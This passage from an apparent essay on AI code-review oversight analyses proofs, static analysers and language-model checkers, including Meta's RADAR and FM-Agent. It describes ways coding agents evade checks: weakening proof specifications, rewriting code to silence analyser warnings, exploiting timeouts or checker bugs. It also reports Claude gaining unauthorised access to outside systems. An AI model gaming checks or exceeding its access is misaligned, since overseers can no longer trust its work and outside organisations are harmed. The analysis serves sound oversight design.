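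RADAR selects the safest diffs, so its low incident rate doesn't show that it reviews code as well as people do. In the paper's example of how the risk score works, flagging the riskiest 10% of diffs catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Even without any review, the flagged diffs would then cause incidents at more than 13 times the rate of the rest. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign diffs to RADAR at random.

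### What a check must do to count as oversight

A tool can find many bugs without giving people much control over an agent. A check counts as oversight only if it covers the harm in question, the agent cannot alter the specification or the checker, a person can see every exception, and the result arrives before the change is merged.

Covering the harm is the hardest of these for the tools in use today. Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, separates universal properties, which every program should have, from arbitrary properties, which are specific to one program. Memory safety and the absence of data races are universal. A rule that each voter can vote only once is arbitrary. Infer and Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries deal mostly with universal properties, and an agent can do a lot of damage without violating any of them:

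- It can get a business rule wrong. If an agent changes the bank's fee from 5 to 50, the code still uses the same memory cells and leaves the same frame unchanged.
- It can leak data through a permitted channel. An agent asked to make failed transfers easier to trace might write each customer's name and balance to a log that hundreds of employees can read. The program has permission to write to the log, so no memory error occurs. RADAR's language model treats added logging as a safe change, although it also looks for exposed secrets.
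- It can set a bad configuration. Suppose the daily transfer limit is in a settings file and an agent adds three zeros. The proof about transfer covers every possible limit, so it is still valid, and the verifier has no changed function to recheck.
- It can cause harm outside the code it submits, since agents run commands and open network connections while they work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A proof about a diff has no bearing on such actions.

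Better specifications can deal with some of these harms. A postcondition can state that the fee is 5, and the program can refuse to start with a limit above some maximum. A rule against the leak is harder to write. The bank could require the log to be the same whatever the customer's balance is, but a Hoare triple can't express this directly, because the requirement compares two runs of the program and a triple describes only one. Taint analysis, the method behind Facebook's Zoncolan, could flag the new line in the log. An agent's own actions need barriers such as sandboxes and limited permissions.

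### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

An agent can weaken a check by changing what it requires, what it assumes or whether it runs. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Agents have already tried this in the xv6 project and elsewhere.

A company can store the specifications, the accepted assumptions and the checker's settings where agents can propose changes but only people can approve them. It can also run the final check on a machine that the agents don't control. Meta's RADAR has a simple rule of this kind, which is that it doesn't land diffs from runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents don't change the test infrastructure without human oversight.

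Analysers usually have no specification to weaken, though their settings and lists of ignored warnings need the same protection. But an agent can satisfy an analyser without changing these, by rewriting the code until the warning disappears. The earlier edit that gave two methods different locks would silence RacerD this way. This works much less well against a verifier with a fixed specification, because any code that a sound verifier accepts meets the specification.

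### Exceptions and missing results

For a verifier, an exception is anything it accepts without proof, such as an axiom, a function marked as correct, or an assumed specification for a library. Software can list these exceptions automatically. A list of axioms exposed one shortcut in the xv6 project, while the assumption of a fresh disk after a restart went unnoticed in an agent's notes. Reviewers can miss items in a long list just as they can in long notes, so it would help to show them only the exceptions that a diff adds, much as Infer comments only on new issues.

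Analysers do worse here because if Infer skips a path or fails to collect a source file, its report can look the same as one for clean code. For oversight, the tool would have to report which changed functions it analysed and where it stopped early.

RADAR delays landing an approved diff to give people a chance to reject it. However, 25,000 reviews a day is about 17 a minute, so nobody could look at more than a small share of them. Unless something flags the unusual diffs, the delay adds little oversight.

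Analysers usually finish in time, and so do verifiers when the old proof still works or the agent repairs it before submitting the diff. When a tool does run out of time, oversight depends on how the timeout is treated. If it counted as a pass, an agent could get code accepted by making it too complicated to check, but if it counts as a failure, the diff goes to a person, and human review is already the bottleneck. If a verifier couldn't decide on 5% of 25,000 diffs in a day, people would have 1,250 to review, including some correct diffs whose proofs only lack a lemma.

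### Language models that reason about diffs

In several newer checks, a language model reasons about the code, so no specification in formal logic is needed. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave a model two diffs meant to fix the same bug and asked whether they would pass and fail the same tests. The model could read the codebase but couldn't run it.

In semi-formal reasoning, the model has to fill in a template to compare two diffs. It states what each diff changes, traces each test through the code, and then either names a test on which the diffs differ or concludes that there is none. In an example from the web framework Django, both diffs were supposed to print the last two digits of a year. One called format, which looks like Python's built-in function, but the same file defined its own format function that expects a date, so the diff would crash when it passed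 a number. Without the template, the model assumed the call was to the built-in function and judged the diffs equivalent, but when it had to fill in the template, it looked up the definition and found the error.

On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the template raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%, with nearly three times as many steps. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0% on pairs with the same results, but only from 78.6% to 82.9% on pairs with different results. The pairs with different results matter more for oversight, because a mistake means treating a faulty diff as equivalent to a working one, and the model still did this for about one in six of these pairs.

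Ugare and Chandra also tested the method on 200 randomly chosen diffs written by a code agent, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 87% for the same agent without the template. But the model could see the correct fix and its tests, whereas someone reviewing a new diff has no correct fix to compare it with.

The template is meant to stop the model from skipping cases, and Ugare and Chandra compare it to a certificate. But the model's arguments can still have gaps that a proof checker would reject. When Ugare and Chandra analysed the remaining errors, they found that the model sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed a library's behaviour from a function's name, or noticed real differences but wrongly dismissed them as irrelevant.

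Equivalence here also depends on the tests. If no test covers self-transfers, the agent's faulty edit to the bank's transfer function would count as equivalent.

### Hoare logic in English

Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-Agent*, keep the structure of Hoare logic but write the preconditions and postconditions in English. Their system works in three steps:

1. It starts with the functions at the top of the program and works down. A language model writes a specification for each function, based mainly on what its callers expect.
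2. The model goes through the function block by block, starting from the precondition and working out what must be true after each block. If the result doesn't imply the postcondition, FM-Agent records a possible bug.
3. It tries up to ten times to write a test that triggers the bug in the complete program. It reports only the bugs it can trigger.

Using the callers helps prevent a model from copying a bug in the code into the specification, a problem described in the previous section. Ding and colleagues give an example from CCC, a C compiler that Claude wrote. One function checks whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it rejects any word whose first character isn't one of 16, so it wrongly rejects nullptr. When a model wrote the specification from the function's own code, it included the 16-character rule as intended behaviour. When the model used the callers, its specification required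 the function to recognise the keywords of the C standards, so the code failed the check.

Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on four AI-written systems with 277,000 lines of code in total:

| System | Lines of code | New bugs |
|---|---|---|
| CCC, a compiler | 143,000 | 339 |
| VibeTensor, a machine-learning library | 108,000 | 141 |
| VibeOS, an operating system | 15,000 | 23 |
| Bespoke OLAP, a database engine | 11,000 | 19 |

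The work took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens, or roughly 12,000 tokens per line of code. A simpler version, tested on CCC, found only 57 bugs. It wrote specifications from the code and asked the model directly whether the code met them. A proof of memory safety would miss many of the 522 bugs. For instance, one database query cut off a number's decimals instead of rounding it, and a network function in VibeOS always failed if the time limit was under 10 milliseconds.

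After an edit, FM-Agent rechecks the changed functions, the functions whose specifications changed, and the callers of those functions. This closely resembles modular verification. FM-Agent also uses a description of the edit's purpose to look for functions that the code agent should have changed but didn't. A verifier with unchanged specifications wouldn't detect such an omission.

FM-Agent isn't sound, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, and it handles only sequential code. In a preliminary test, Claude correctly predicted the results of small functions in 438 of 444 cases (98.6%). At that accuracy, ten steps in a row would all be right about 87% of the time, assuming independent errors. Adding steps to a formal proof doesn't make it less reliable, because the checker examines each one.

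### Tests for a single diff

Meta also has language models write new tests for each diff. The system infers what the diff is supposed to do, creates versions of the code with deliberate faults, and writes tests that would catch those faults. Other checks, some based on language models, then filter out test failures that are probably false alarms. An engineer sees a report only if a test seems to have caught a bug.

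The tests don't become part of the codebase, so nobody has to maintain them. The system writes them only after the agent submits its diff, which makes it harder for the agent to write code that merely passes them. In the transfer example, such a system might well test passing the same account twice, a case that a fixed set of tests had left out. But it might also infer the wrong purpose from the diff. Meta's description of the method gives no figures for how many bugs it catches or misses.

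### How much a stated rule helps

The bugs that matter most here are often logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule that it is supposed to follow, usually without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of finding them with language models. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four open-source projects, including the database SQLite, which between them had 21 known logic bugs. In some trials the model had to work out the rule from the code, and in others the researchers supplied it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports the results:

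| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model writes an informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a language model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a language model | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 the model had found by reading the code |

(Symbolic execution runs code with symbols in place of specific values, as VeriFast does.) The two simplest methods did best, and both improved greatly when the researchers gave the model the rule. So writing down what code must do is useful even if nobody proves that the code does it. The improvement is probably larger than a company could expect, because the researchers knew about each bug and could supply the exact rule it broke. Someone writing specifications for new code would have to think of that rule without knowing about the bug.

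Agents are quickly getting better at reviewing code. Without the rule, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 of the 21 bugs, while Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Ugare and Chandra's results probably understate what current models can do, because they come from Opus 4.5 and a weaker model. But Mythos 5.2 still missed six bugs, so a diff shouldn't be approved just because an agent found no bugs in it.

### Should proofs replace human review?

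Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove that its code is correct than have people review it. If that worked, nobody would need to read AI-written code, just as hardly anyone reads the machine code that a compiler produces. He argues that for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. In his view, language models make proofs much cheaper, and the growing amount of AI-written code makes them more useful. He accepts that people still have to get the specification right, but expects this to take far less work than writing proofs by hand. Agents could help by translating specifications between formal and ordinary language, and he considers the risk of mistranslation manageable.

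In an interview titled *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, explains why it needn't matter who wrote a proof. He says Lean is a large program, but users only have to trust its kernel. They can also export a proof and run it through other checkers, two of which are themselves verified. An agent that exploited a bug in one checker would then have to get past the others too.

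Using several checkers is a sensible precaution because checkers have bugs. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's researchers found previously unknown bugs in the Rust compiler and in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the Linux kernel. Keles notes that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider the possibility that a language model has exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

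Keles is optimistic about formal verification but argues that its results are hard for people to check. Anyone can confirm a reported bug by running the failing input. A proof covers every input, and a mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the prover can undermine it. People trusted seL4 and CompCert partly because experts had spent years on them, other researchers had reviewed the work, and further projects had built on it, but bugs still turned up. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of software tenfold and the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, which is far more than experts can review that thoroughly. He wants people to stop calling software formally verified and instead state which of its properties have been proved and what the proof assumes.

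He also doubts that proofs suit every part of a program. He compares a database to a car's engine, which one can specify precisely, and a user interface to its seats, whose comfort depends on taste. One can prove particular properties of a user interface, but there is no complete definition of "correct" for it.

Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software library in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, including race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs but argue that it doesn't establish the code is correct, since nobody had checked the formal model or the specification. They cite a study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translated statements, but only 60.5% had the same meaning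 as the original.

Kleppmann also expects specifications to become the main difficulty, so the disagreement is about how much human work that leaves. A person can read the specification for a function like transfer in a minute. But if thousands of diffs a day came with new specifications, people would be overloaded again, this time with logic to read instead of code.

Diffs that aren't meant to change a program's behaviour are the best candidates for landing based on a proof, because they need no new specification. RADAR's language model already treats behaviour-preserving refactoring and dead-code removal as safe. For these diffs, an equivalence check could replace the model's estimate with a definite answer. A language model might well approve the agent's edit to `transfer` as harmless refactoring, but the edit would fail an equivalence check and go to a person.

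If a diff is meant to change behaviour, such as by raising the fee from 5 to 50, the bank could require a person to approve the new specification and have a verifier check that the code charges the specified fee. The person would then review only one number, however many lines the agent had rewritten.
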